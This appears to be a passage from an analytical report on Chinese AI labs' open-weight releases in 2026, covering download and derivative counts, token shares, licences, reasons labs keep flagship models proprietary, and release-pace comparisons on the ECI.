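Small models are the likely reason. They need little compute and are convenient for automated tests, and models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. By May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, had 108 million downloads. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model when it came out that January, had 11.7 million. Part of the imbalance reflects how many small models there are, since according to Hugging Face the typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters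 gets only about four times as many downloads as one above 100 billion.

China's share also depends heavily on model size. Among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters on Lambert and Brand's list, Chinese models have 79% of the downloads. Among the top ten between 100 and 250 billion, they have 25%, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accounts for nearly half.

To compare models fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a rival of similar size at the same age:

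relative adoption = downloads of the model after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days

Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 on this measure after 30 days, while its predecessor, GLM-4.7, never reached 1. The measure corrects for model size, but automated downloads still inflate both its numerator and denominator.

Company-supplied figures need more care. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads in six months with Hugging Face's 2026 counts for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million). Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Six months at that rate would total less than 1 billion, so Alibaba is probably also counting downloads from other websites or of other kinds of model.

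Articles also repeat old figures as if they were current. In August 2026, The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* described the 41% figure as covering "the past year", although the underlying data ended in February.

### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made by adapting another one, for instance by training Qwen further on medical records. On Hugging Face, a tag identifies the parent model. Making a derivative takes more commitment than downloading a model, so derivative counts are better evidence of influence than download counts, but the totals vary with the definition of a derivative.

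Luong gives more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. The Spring 2026 report gives more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 when counting every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's summer report, along with a growth rate of 180 to 210 a day. At that rate, the spring figure of 113,000 would have reached 140,000 to 145,000 by mid-August, so the two reports probably use similar counting rules for these figures. Rai reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000.

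Many derivatives are the same model in a different file format. Lambert and Brand exclude the common conversions for home computers and count only derivatives with more than five downloads. By that count, 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Alibaba's Qwen models alone accounted for 69%. The Chinese share is therefore nearly all Alibaba's and barely measures the influence of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

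### Tokens and servers

Downloads and derivatives don't measure how much a model is used. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) repeats the summer report's caution that activity on Hugging Face does not measure paid access, private deployments or market share. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models, counts the tokens each model handles.

The share also depends on the denominator. Lambert and Brand found in OpenRouter's data that Chinese models handled 72.7% of tokens in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier, but they counted only each month's ten most-used open models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* found that open models from all countries handled 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter and proprietary models 30.9%. If both shares had held at the same time, Chinese open models would have handled about half of all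 tokens there. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens, but the same ranking could occur with quite different shares.

Token counts also favor cheap models. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half the spending, according to Fortune (2026), so its average token cost about seven times as much as everyone else's. Developers evidently send bulk work to cheap models and pay more for jobs they consider harder or more valuable.

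OpenRouter's customers are an unusual sample. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter's data as a general measure because its users and selection of models are limited and it leans toward models that are hard to buy elsewhere. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in the data, nor does someone in China who uses ByteDance's Doubao app. The shares are also volatile. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the open-model tokens. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% to 31.1% in seven months.

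Internet scans can find models that people run on their own machines. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a free program for this purpose. Meta's Llama was the most common family, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether the researchers counted machines, sightings or days online. Llama came first even though about 30% of the machines were in China and just over 20% were in the United States, according to SecurityWeek.

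The scan is a useful check on the download figures, because an automated test that fetches a model and then deletes it inflates downloads but leaves nothing for a scan to find. But the sample only covers people who run small models and have exposed them to the internet, usually by changing a setting. More than a third of the machines appeared only once. Many machines hold several models, and 40,694 have both Llama and Qwen2, so the families' shares can add up to more than 100%. A model on disk may also be unused.

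### Licences

A licence can limit what people do with weights they have downloaded. Longpre and colleagues sorted licences by their terms. In 2025, models with open-use licences, which allow nearly any purpose, had 55.1% of downloads. Models with an acceptable-use policy, which forbids listed purposes, had 9.7%, and those with licences that mainly require users to credit the developer had 3.0%. Another 31.2% went to models with no documented licence, which a cautious company may avoid. A small but growing remainder went to models whose licences forbid commercial use. Some developers also "gate" their models, requiring users to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading.

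Licence terms hardly matter for measuring capability, because a tester can run the weights whatever the terms, but they matter a good deal for measuring influence. A business can't build a product on a model licensed only for research, yet that model counts the same as any other in the release and download shares. Lambert and Brand count weights under any licence.

### A monthly counting rule

The supply shares need only public announcements and a spreadsheet. On the last day of each month:

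1. Use a fixed list of laboratories. Add a newcomer when one of its models scores among the ten best Chinese models on a public index, and leave earlier months as they were.
2. Count releases over the previous twelve months. Treat models that a laboratory announces together as one release, whatever the number of sizes and file formats. If it publishes some and keeps others private, count one open and one proprietary release.
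3. Identify each laboratory's flagship, including any it has announced but not yet released.
4. Classify a model as open-weight if any member of the public can download its complete weights that day. A form to fill in is acceptable, but approval case by case is not.
5. Record the licence separately as open use, conditional, non-commercial or undocumented.
6. Report the flagship share first, as a count ("2 of 5") as well as a percentage, because one laboratory's decision can move it by 20 points.

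The monthly download figure is this month's total minus last month's for models less than a year old. It should be reported by size class, with repackaged models that have no country kept separate. Totals can occasionally fall, as a user found in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, so a negative month should be set aside rather than treated as lost users. Derivative and token shares need their own columns, each with its denominator, because averaging them with the supply shares would produce a meaningless number.

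Models whose developers have promised weights but not posted them go in a "pending" column and count as proprietary. If laboratory D in the example had announced its flagship as open but uploaded nothing, the flagship share would be 1 of 5, or 20%, and would rise to 40% if D posted the weights. Once a developer posts the complete weights of the promised model, not just a smaller version, the model counts as open from that month on, and the counts for earlier months don't change.

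If a model's weights are still unreleased after three months, it no longer counts toward the higher figure either. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but Hugging Face reports that people stay engaged with an open model for about six weeks on average, so weights released later than that will probably have much less influence.

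## Why Chinese labs keep some flagship models proprietary

Alibaba's best language model was proprietary in May 2026, available for download in August and proprietary again in November. A count of open-weight flagships shows these reversals but not the reasons for them, which affect what to expect next. If Alibaba keeps models proprietary to earn money from them, its next flagship will probably be proprietary too, but if it was reacting to a rival or to officials, the policy could change again within months.

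### Which models closed, and when

Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 but offers its newer flagship, Ernie 5.0, only through its own services. Tencent does the same with its best Hunyuan models, according to ChinaTalk's April 2026 newsletter article *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*.

Alibaba kept its largest models, the Max line, proprietary from the line's start in January 2025 and opened most of its smaller ones. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the turn toward closed models to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, but the earlier Max models were also closed, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*.

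In spring 2026 the closures spread further down the range. Alibaba had opened the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in February. Around the start of April it released three models in three days without weights: an image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus, which it designed for agents. Qwen3.7-Max followed in May, also closed. Alibaba did open the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Jordamøn reports that it promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

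Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5-Turbo the same spring, and ChinaTalk concluded that the whole Chinese industry was moving away from open weights. But that summer, Z.ai and Moonshot kept trading the lead among open-weight models (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*), and Alibaba joined them. In July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 and promised its weights "soon" (The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*).

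Alibaba largely kept that promise. It put the full model, Qwen3.8-Max, on sale on August 2 and published its weights on August 13, the first time it had released weights for a Max model. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro the same day. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the release of Qwen's weights to within a week of August 2, but Lv was writing on August 13, so that date is more reliable.

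The downloadable version does less than the paid one. According to Qwen's model card, its reasoning can't be turned off and it handles only text, whereas the paid version also accepts images. It takes in 262,144 tokens at once by default, compared with a million for the paid version. Under a counting rule that requires complete weights, Alibaba's flagship was therefore still proprietary in August. Under a looser rule, it would count as open until November. Among the six main developers, the choice of rule alone changes the open-weight share of flagships by 17 percentage points.

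On November 16 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and said smaller versions would follow soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This was a return to Alibaba's usual practice, since Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model whose weights it has ever published. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, instead contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships.

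### Moonshot and the wait for weights

Moonshot has kept its flagships open. It announced K3 as an open model on July 16 and published the weights 11 days later, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the next version in October and promised the weights by November 4, a deadline the company met.

| Model | On sale | Weights | Delay |
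|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2 | August 13, text only | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max | November 16 | None promised | – |

Some outlets date both the launch of K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights a day later, probably because of the time difference with Beijing, but the delay is 12 days either way. Waiting for the weights before recording the model adds only those 12 days to the measured lag. The delay matters more for testing. Before the weights came out, Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" still described an intention and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers. Moonshot was also the only company selling the model during those 12 days.

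Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it openly. Maier explains that during training, the company saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily. It traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

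Moonshot then measured the effect of removing the security material on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version that had kept the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

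Moonshot says it wants to avoid releasing open weights that push the absolute limit of hacking ability. K3.1 Pro scored 81% without the material, but would have beaten the 85.7% that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored on the same test if the material had been left in. Outsiders can't rerun the test, and 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. The comparison also shows that Moonshot has built a model that is better at hacking than the one it published. A lab that releases its flagship's weights can therefore be more capable than those weights suggest, at least at hacking.

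### Five explanations and what each predicts

More than one of the usual explanations for keeping models proprietary may be right. Analysts can partly distinguish between them by looking for the other effects each would have.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Need for revenue | Companies close the models that customers will pay most for, and put commercial terms on large ones they open |
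| Too few chips to serve users | Closed models come with queues, tight usage limits or rising prices |
| Leadership changes at Qwen | Alibaba changes course soon after the turnover, and other laboratories don't |
| Fear of misuse | Companies close dangerous models even when they would earn little, and open harmless ones even when they would earn a lot |
| Government preference | Many laboratories close at about the same time, and foreigners lose paid access too |

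**Revenue** is the explanation that fits the most cases. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any hosting business can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down. Keeping the model proprietary avoids this because there is only one seller. Weijin Research, in *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings*, summarizes a related argument by Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the survey of open models discussed earlier. He argues that developers of closed models can invest their earnings in the next model and learn from how customers use the current one, while open developers get much less revenue and usage information.

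ChinaTalk attributed the spring closures to a shortage of money. It estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and noted that the Chinese state had barely begun to fund laboratories. That argument now fits the start-ups less well, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have raised billions of dollars since April. But both still publish their weights, which is consistent with the revenue explanation because they are under less pressure to earn money.

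Alibaba has more specific reasons. Jordamøn reports that the company wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year. Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool, around the time of the spring closures. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines later need cloud computing for their finished products. By that reasoning, the profitable policy is to give away small models and charge for large ones, as Alibaba usually does.

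Even Qwen3.8-Max, the exception in August, requires some companies to get a separate licence. The requirement applies to companies that sell access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, once their revenue passes $50 million a year.

Revenue alone doesn't explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max. Rivalry with Moonshot is a plausible reason, because Alibaba had less to gain from keeping the model proprietary once K3, a slightly stronger model, was free. But K3.1 Pro was also free when Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max. Cost may explain the different choice. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average task cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, so the newer model may be easier to sell at a profit.

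**A shortage of chips** could lead a lab to close a model, to save its limited capacity for paying customers, or to open it, so that other companies can run it on their own chips. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights even though demand had surged within 48 hours and strained its capacity. Alibaba cut its prices by a quarter when it launched Qwen4-Max, which a company short of chips would not normally do. But the new model needs less computing for each answer, so Alibaba could have cut prices without having chips to spare.

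**Leadership changes** at Qwen came before the closed releases of spring 2026, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* links the two. New managers may have extended the policy of keeping models closed to more models, but they can't have started it, because the Max line had been closed since January 2025. The changes at Qwen also can't explain why Baidu and Z.ai have closed models.

**Fear of misuse** affects how Chinese companies train their models, but there is little sign that it determines which ones they open. Stan reports that Alibaba removed material meant to improve cyberattack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data. Alibaba kept that model's weights private, but Moonshot took much the same precaution and published its weights. The spring closures also included an image generator, which would not help a hacker, though it could be misused in other ways.

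**The government's wishes** are the hardest to judge from outside. Potkin (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* that officials met technology companies in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among those present, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

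Ten days after that report, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also called for security and control, and argues that the central government had not decided how to balance these goals. The Beijing city government promoted K3 as the world's largest open-source model.

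In October the central government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws. The draft rules were open for public comment when AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported them.

Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek still published large models within six weeks of the July report, and Moonshot published another after the October draft. Alibaba also sells access to Qwen4-Max priced in dollars, which would be odd if officials had told it to keep foreigners out. A general ban was therefore not in force by early November. Officials may still have privately pressured Alibaba alone, but outsiders could not distinguish the result from a business decision.

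Alibaba most likely keeps some models closed mainly for revenue. The August release was an exception, probably made partly because of K3. If Moonshot or DeepSeek closes its next flagship and overseas customers lose paid access to other Chinese models around the same time, the government explanation becomes much stronger. If Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max once it has a better model to sell, that would support the revenue explanation.

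### What observers lose

Analysts need a model's parameter count and architecture to estimate how much computing it took to train and how many chips it takes to run. Outsiders can't inspect either in a closed model, and Alibaba disclosed neither for Qwen3.7-Max. By contrast, outsiders know that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters in 92 layers and uses 95 billion of them for each token.

A company can still describe a closed model, but outsiders have to take its word for the details. Alibaba stated that Qwen3-Max had a trillion parameters. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Qwen4-Max in detail, including its main network of 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active at a time, and another 328 billion parameters that work as a kind of cache.

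Published figures can conflict, and open weights let anyone settle the question by inspecting the files. Leung reported that K3 uses about 50 billion parameters for each token. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives about 104 billion for K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot made that model by training K3 further, which would not normally double the number.

Proprietary models are also harder to test independently. A tester using a paid interface has to send the questions to the developer, which is a problem for benchmarks that depend on secrecy, and the developer can change the model between tests. A tester who has downloaded the weights can keep the questions private and repeat the same test years later, as CAISI could with its copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

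Without independent tests, observers have to rely on developers' own comparisons, which can disagree. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported a score of 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 in its announcement, while Alibaba's charts showed 59.6%. The difference of almost seven points is larger than many of the leads developers announce, and it presumably comes from how the companies ran the test or selected the results.

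A tracker that follows only open-weight models also understates the Chinese frontier when the best Chinese model is closed. On May 19, the day Qwen3.7-Max came out, such a tracker would have put China 6.0 months behind the United States on the ECI instead of 5.2.

So far that error is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. It would grow if Alibaba kept its flagships closed and improved faster than its open rivals, and the open-weight data would not show this.

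### What a paid interface still shows

Independent testers' scores are the most useful evidence from a paid interface. Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.7-Max fifth or seventh on its Intelligence Index, depending on how rival models' reasoning settings were counted. It also reported that the model generated about 97 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with an average of 35 million.

A closed model's price and speed give hints about its size. To produce each token, the chips read all the active parameters from memory, so a model with fewer of them is usually faster and cheaper to run on the same hardware. In principle, an observer can compare a closed model's price and speed with those of a similar model of known size.

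Qwen3.8-Max is a natural reference for Qwen3.7-Max. It has 95 billion active parameters, costs $2.00 per million input tokens and produces 77.6 tokens a second. Qwen3.7-Max cost $2.50 and produced 208.3. If price rises in proportion to active parameters, Qwen3.7-Max has

95 × 2.50 / 2.00 ≈ 119 billion

and if speed falls in proportion to them, it has

95 × 77.6 / 208.3 ≈ 35 billion.

The estimates differ more than threefold. Alibaba may have run Qwen3.7-Max on faster chips, served fewer customers on each chip or charged a larger margin, and any of these would invalidate the calculation.

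The price method does work for Qwen4-Max, which costs $1.50. It gives 71 billion active parameters, exactly the number Alibaba disclosed. The match may be luck, because Alibaba can change a model's price without changing its size. In July, for example, it sold the preview of Qwen 3.8 at a tenth of its standard price.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, may indicate how much spare computing capacity a company has. If a developer tightens them just after a popular launch and relaxes them when it adds capacity, a chip shortage is a reasonable guess. But limits also deter competitors from collecting answers in bulk to train their own models, and large customers can often negotiate higher ones. A single reading is weak evidence, so limits are best tracked over time, alongside prices and response speeds.

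### Does closing a model mean the laboratory is ahead?

A common and somewhat plausible explanation is that a laboratory closes a model when it has pulled ahead of its rivals and has something to protect. ChinaTalk observes that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for, so a laboratory with a mediocre model has good reason to release it openly. Qwen3.7-Max also fits this explanation, since it was closed and was the best Chinese model when it came out.

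But of the six models that set a new Chinese record on the ECI between January and August 2026, four had open weights: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3. One of the two closed models, Qwen3.6-Plus, held the record for only a week before the open-weight GLM-5.1 passed it.

Qwen4-Max is even weaker evidence that closing a model is a sign of leadership. It came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, whose weights were already public. Closing a model that trailed an open rival on at least one important test makes sense if Alibaba wanted to sell it.

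Withholding the weights would also not be enough to hide a laboratory's lead, because testers can buy access to a model once it is on sale and measure its performance. When a flagship becomes proprietary, the sensible response is to keep its last independently tested score, test the new version through the paid interface, and raise the laboratory's estimated capability only if the results justify it.

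## What the pace of releases shows

Labs announce release dates for both open-weight and proprietary models, so the pace of releases is easy to track, but a lab that releases models more often does not necessarily improve faster. Between July 12, 2025 and July 16, 2026, OpenAI released 20 of the models that Epoch AI scored on the ECI and Moonshot released five, yet Moonshot's best score rose by 16.8 points and OpenAI's by 14.2.

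### Which date counts, and which models

One model can have several release dates. Moonshot put a coding preview of Kimi K2.6 into beta on April 13, 2026 and released the model itself a week later, according to longform.social (2026). Kimi K3 went on sale 11 days before its weights came out. In the meantime, the Hugging Face page where the weights would later appear showed a countdown, so software that logs a release whenever a new page goes up would have recorded the weights too early.

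Dating a model by its official release instead of its preview can move the date by months. DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on April 24, 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). The official version of V4 Pro followed 111 days later, on August 13, but anyone could already download and use the preview in April.

The most useful release date is the first day any member of the public can use the model, whatever the developer calls the launch. Independent testers can start work that day, and the rule also works for proprietary models, whose weights are never released. By this rule, V4 dates from April, and Claude Mythos Preview doesn't count as a release because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

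A tracker also has to separate new generations from updates. A new generation has a new base model, which the laboratory trains from scratch on trillions of tokens in a long first stage called pretraining. For an update, the laboratory trains an existing model further, mostly by post-training, in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results. Updates usually cost far less, so a laboratory can release several for each base model.

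Neither kind of release is worth much as a bare count. MiniMax released M2.5, M2.7 and M3 within 109 days in early 2026, and they scored 146.8, 146.0 and 147.8 on the ECI. That is a gain of one point from three models, well within the uncertainty of the scores. A better measure is

gain per month = (new record − previous record) / (days between them ÷ 30.4)

where a record is the laboratory's own best score so far. Using records means that a cheaper or more specialized model released later doesn't look like a decline.

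### Moonshot from K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi series is a good test case because Epoch has scored six of its models on the same scale.

| Model | On sale | Parameters | ECI | Days since last model | Points gained | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 12, 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 140.6 | | | |
| K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | About 1 trillion | 146.1 | 117 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
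| K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 148.2 | 82 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | About 1 trillion | 151.0 | 83 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| K2.7 Code | June 12, 2026 | Probably 1 trillion | 150.5 | 53 | None | 0 |
| K3 | July 16, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 157.3 | 34 | 6.3 over K2.6 | 2.2 since K2.6 |
| K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Too new for the September data | 99 | | |

Moonshot released a model every 11 weeks on average, but took a year to go from one base model to the next. Updates to K2 raised its score by 10.4 points in nine months, or 1.1 points a month. K3 then added 6.3 points in less than three months.

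The time between two releases is a poor measure of how long the second model took to make, because work on successive models overlaps. Moonshot released K2.7 Code 34 days before K3, but was already building K3 by then. According to Moonshot's launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels (the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) late in K3's development, so the company was using the new base model before its release.

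Bank of America analysts cited by Tom's Hardware (2026) concluded from K3 that large-scale pretraining and a new architecture can still produce a step change despite limited computing power. The scores provide some support for this. But if the errors in the K2.6 and K3 scores are independent, the gain between the two models could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2 points a month, and the low end is barely above the pace of the K2 updates.

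Over the whole period from K2 to K3, Moonshot gained 1.4 points a month. The same calculation for other developers gives:

| Developer | Best ECI on July 12, 2025 | Best ECI on July 16, 2026 | Points per month | Models Epoch scored after the first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 143.0 (Claude Opus 4) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 1.6 | 10 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 (K2) | 157.3 (K3) | 1.4 | 5 |
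| OpenAI | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1.2 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 (May 2025 version of R1) | 149.2 (V4 Pro) | 0.6 | 3 |

Anthropic improved slightly faster than Moonshot, with twice as many models, but the difference is too small to be reliable. Each company's total gain is uncertain by about 3.5 to 4 points, so a year of data isn't enough to rank Anthropic, Moonshot and OpenAI by pace. DeepSeek improved noticeably more slowly than all three.

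The result also depends heavily on the end date. If the comparison had stopped on July 15, the day before K3 appeared, Moonshot's rate would have been 0.9 points a month instead of 1.4. A trend line through all the models depends less on the last one. The line through Moonshot's six scores rises by 13.7 points a year, close to the 13.8 that scaling01 calculated in July with a preliminary score for K3. For OpenAI, scaling01 calculated 14.3 points a year, and for Anthropic 18.1, or 25 with Mythos Preview included.

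Moonshot was therefore improving about as fast as OpenAI and probably more slowly than Anthropic. A laboratory that starts behind will not catch up at that pace, even if it releases models often.

Measuring progress in points per month leaves out cost. Artificial Analysis reported that K3 needed 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 to complete its Intelligence Index, but that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million.

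K3.1 Pro's Intelligence Index score can't be directly compared with K3's because K3 was tested on version 4.1 of the index and K3.1 Pro on version 4.3.2, which has a different set of tests. K3 scored 57.1, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and Artificial Analysis gives K3.1 Pro 55, but the lower score reflects the change in tests rather than a decline in Moonshot's models. On version 4.3.2, K3.1 Pro was behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, as Willison (2026) noted on launch day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

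Moonshot AI reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on its own test of long coding jobs, but outsiders can't convert that into ECI points. Raschka's figures on the Progress Index are more helpful. They show Moonshot's lag behind the US frontier shrinking by 31 days between the releases of K3's and K3.1 Pro's weights, which were 100 days apart. Moonshot therefore made as much progress in 100 days as the US frontier had made in about 131. That is faster than the ECI trend suggests, but it comes from only one pair of releases and a different index.

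### Telling a new base model from an update

Version numbers are marketing, and a laboratory can call anything a new generation. Four checks give a more reliable answer.

**Parameter count** is the quickest check for a new base model. A large change means there is one, as with K3, which is 2.7 times the size of K2. A small change may only reflect an addition to the old model. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* describes K2.5 as K2 with an added vision component of about 425 million parameters. An unchanged count is also inconclusive. The main networks of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are the same size but use different numbers of parameters for each token, so they are almost certainly different base models.

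**Architecture** means the number of layers, the number of experts (the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model divides its work among) and how the layers pass information along. Anyone can read these from the files of an open-weight model. K2 has 384 experts and uses eight for each token, while K3 has 896, uses 16 for each token and has a new attention design. Architecture labels are less dependable than these numbers, since the Hugging Face page for K3.1 Pro carries a new tag, "kimi_k31", although the model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3.

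A model's **knowledge cutoff** is the date after which it can answer few questions about events correctly. A tester can find it by turning off web search, asking about events month by month and looking for the point where accuracy drops sharply. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable because its training text may include other models' statements of their own cutoffs. A much later cutoff than in the previous release suggests a new base model, but a laboratory can also train an old base model on newer information.

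**The technical report** often shows whether a release is a new model or an existing one with more post-training. K3 came with a 47-page report that sets out its new design. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* highlights the report's argument that open developers had made quick progress with post-training while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters. Maier pointed out that K3.1 Pro had only a launch post, but Moonshot states in that post that the model is K3 with much more post-training.

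| | K2.5 | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | K2's 1.04 trillion, plus vision | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Design | K2's, with 384 experts | New, with 896 experts | Based on K3 |
| Result | Update | New base model | Update |

If the checks conflict and both models are open-weight, a tester can compare their weights. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, but models trained from different random starting points have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical.

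### The wait for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its V3 base model in December 2024 and took 16 months to follow it with V4. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, observers had expected V4 at the Lunar New Year in February 2026, then in late February and then in early March, but it was not released at any of those times. Tech Jacks Solutions also noted that DeepSeek had given no official release date, so these dates were observers' guesses.

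A better clue came on April 10, when CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) relayed a Chinese outlet's report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told staff to expect V4 in late April. The timing proved correct, but leaks about the model's size were less accurate. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) gave roughly a trillion parameters, but V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

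Updates during the wait for V4 raised DeepSeek's best ECI score from R1's 139.7 in January 2025 to 146.5 with V3.2 that December. V4 Pro added only 2.8 points, so most of the progress after R1 came before V4, from models that attracted much less attention. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that V4 clearly trailed US models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones.

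DeepSeek has said little publicly about the cause of the delay. In its technical report, the company put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). In a footnote to the announcement, it wrote that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many V4 Pro users it could serve, and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. Both remarks concern the finished model. The footnote confirms that DeepSeek was short of chips for serving customers, but not that it was short of them for training.

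The Chinese outlet 36Kr, in a report translated by ChinaTalk, attributed the delay to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips and to changes in how the company made decisions. Unnamed insiders also described a serious training failure in mid-2025 and disagreement over the direction of training. Index.vn (2026) adds that large training runs on Huawei chips often crashed, that communication between the chips was too slow, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after almost a year of trial and error. Its account is second-hand and draws at least partly on 36Kr, so it is weak independent confirmation.

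Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster presented the delay as a strategic move toward Chinese hardware. This explanation casts a late product in a favorable light, and the account has an obvious interest in promoting domestic chips.

DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei chips, and Huawei confirmed on launch day that its systems would support the model. This work plausibly took months. But DeepSeek also lost senior researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, was short of money and was building a large model with a new design. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these contributed.

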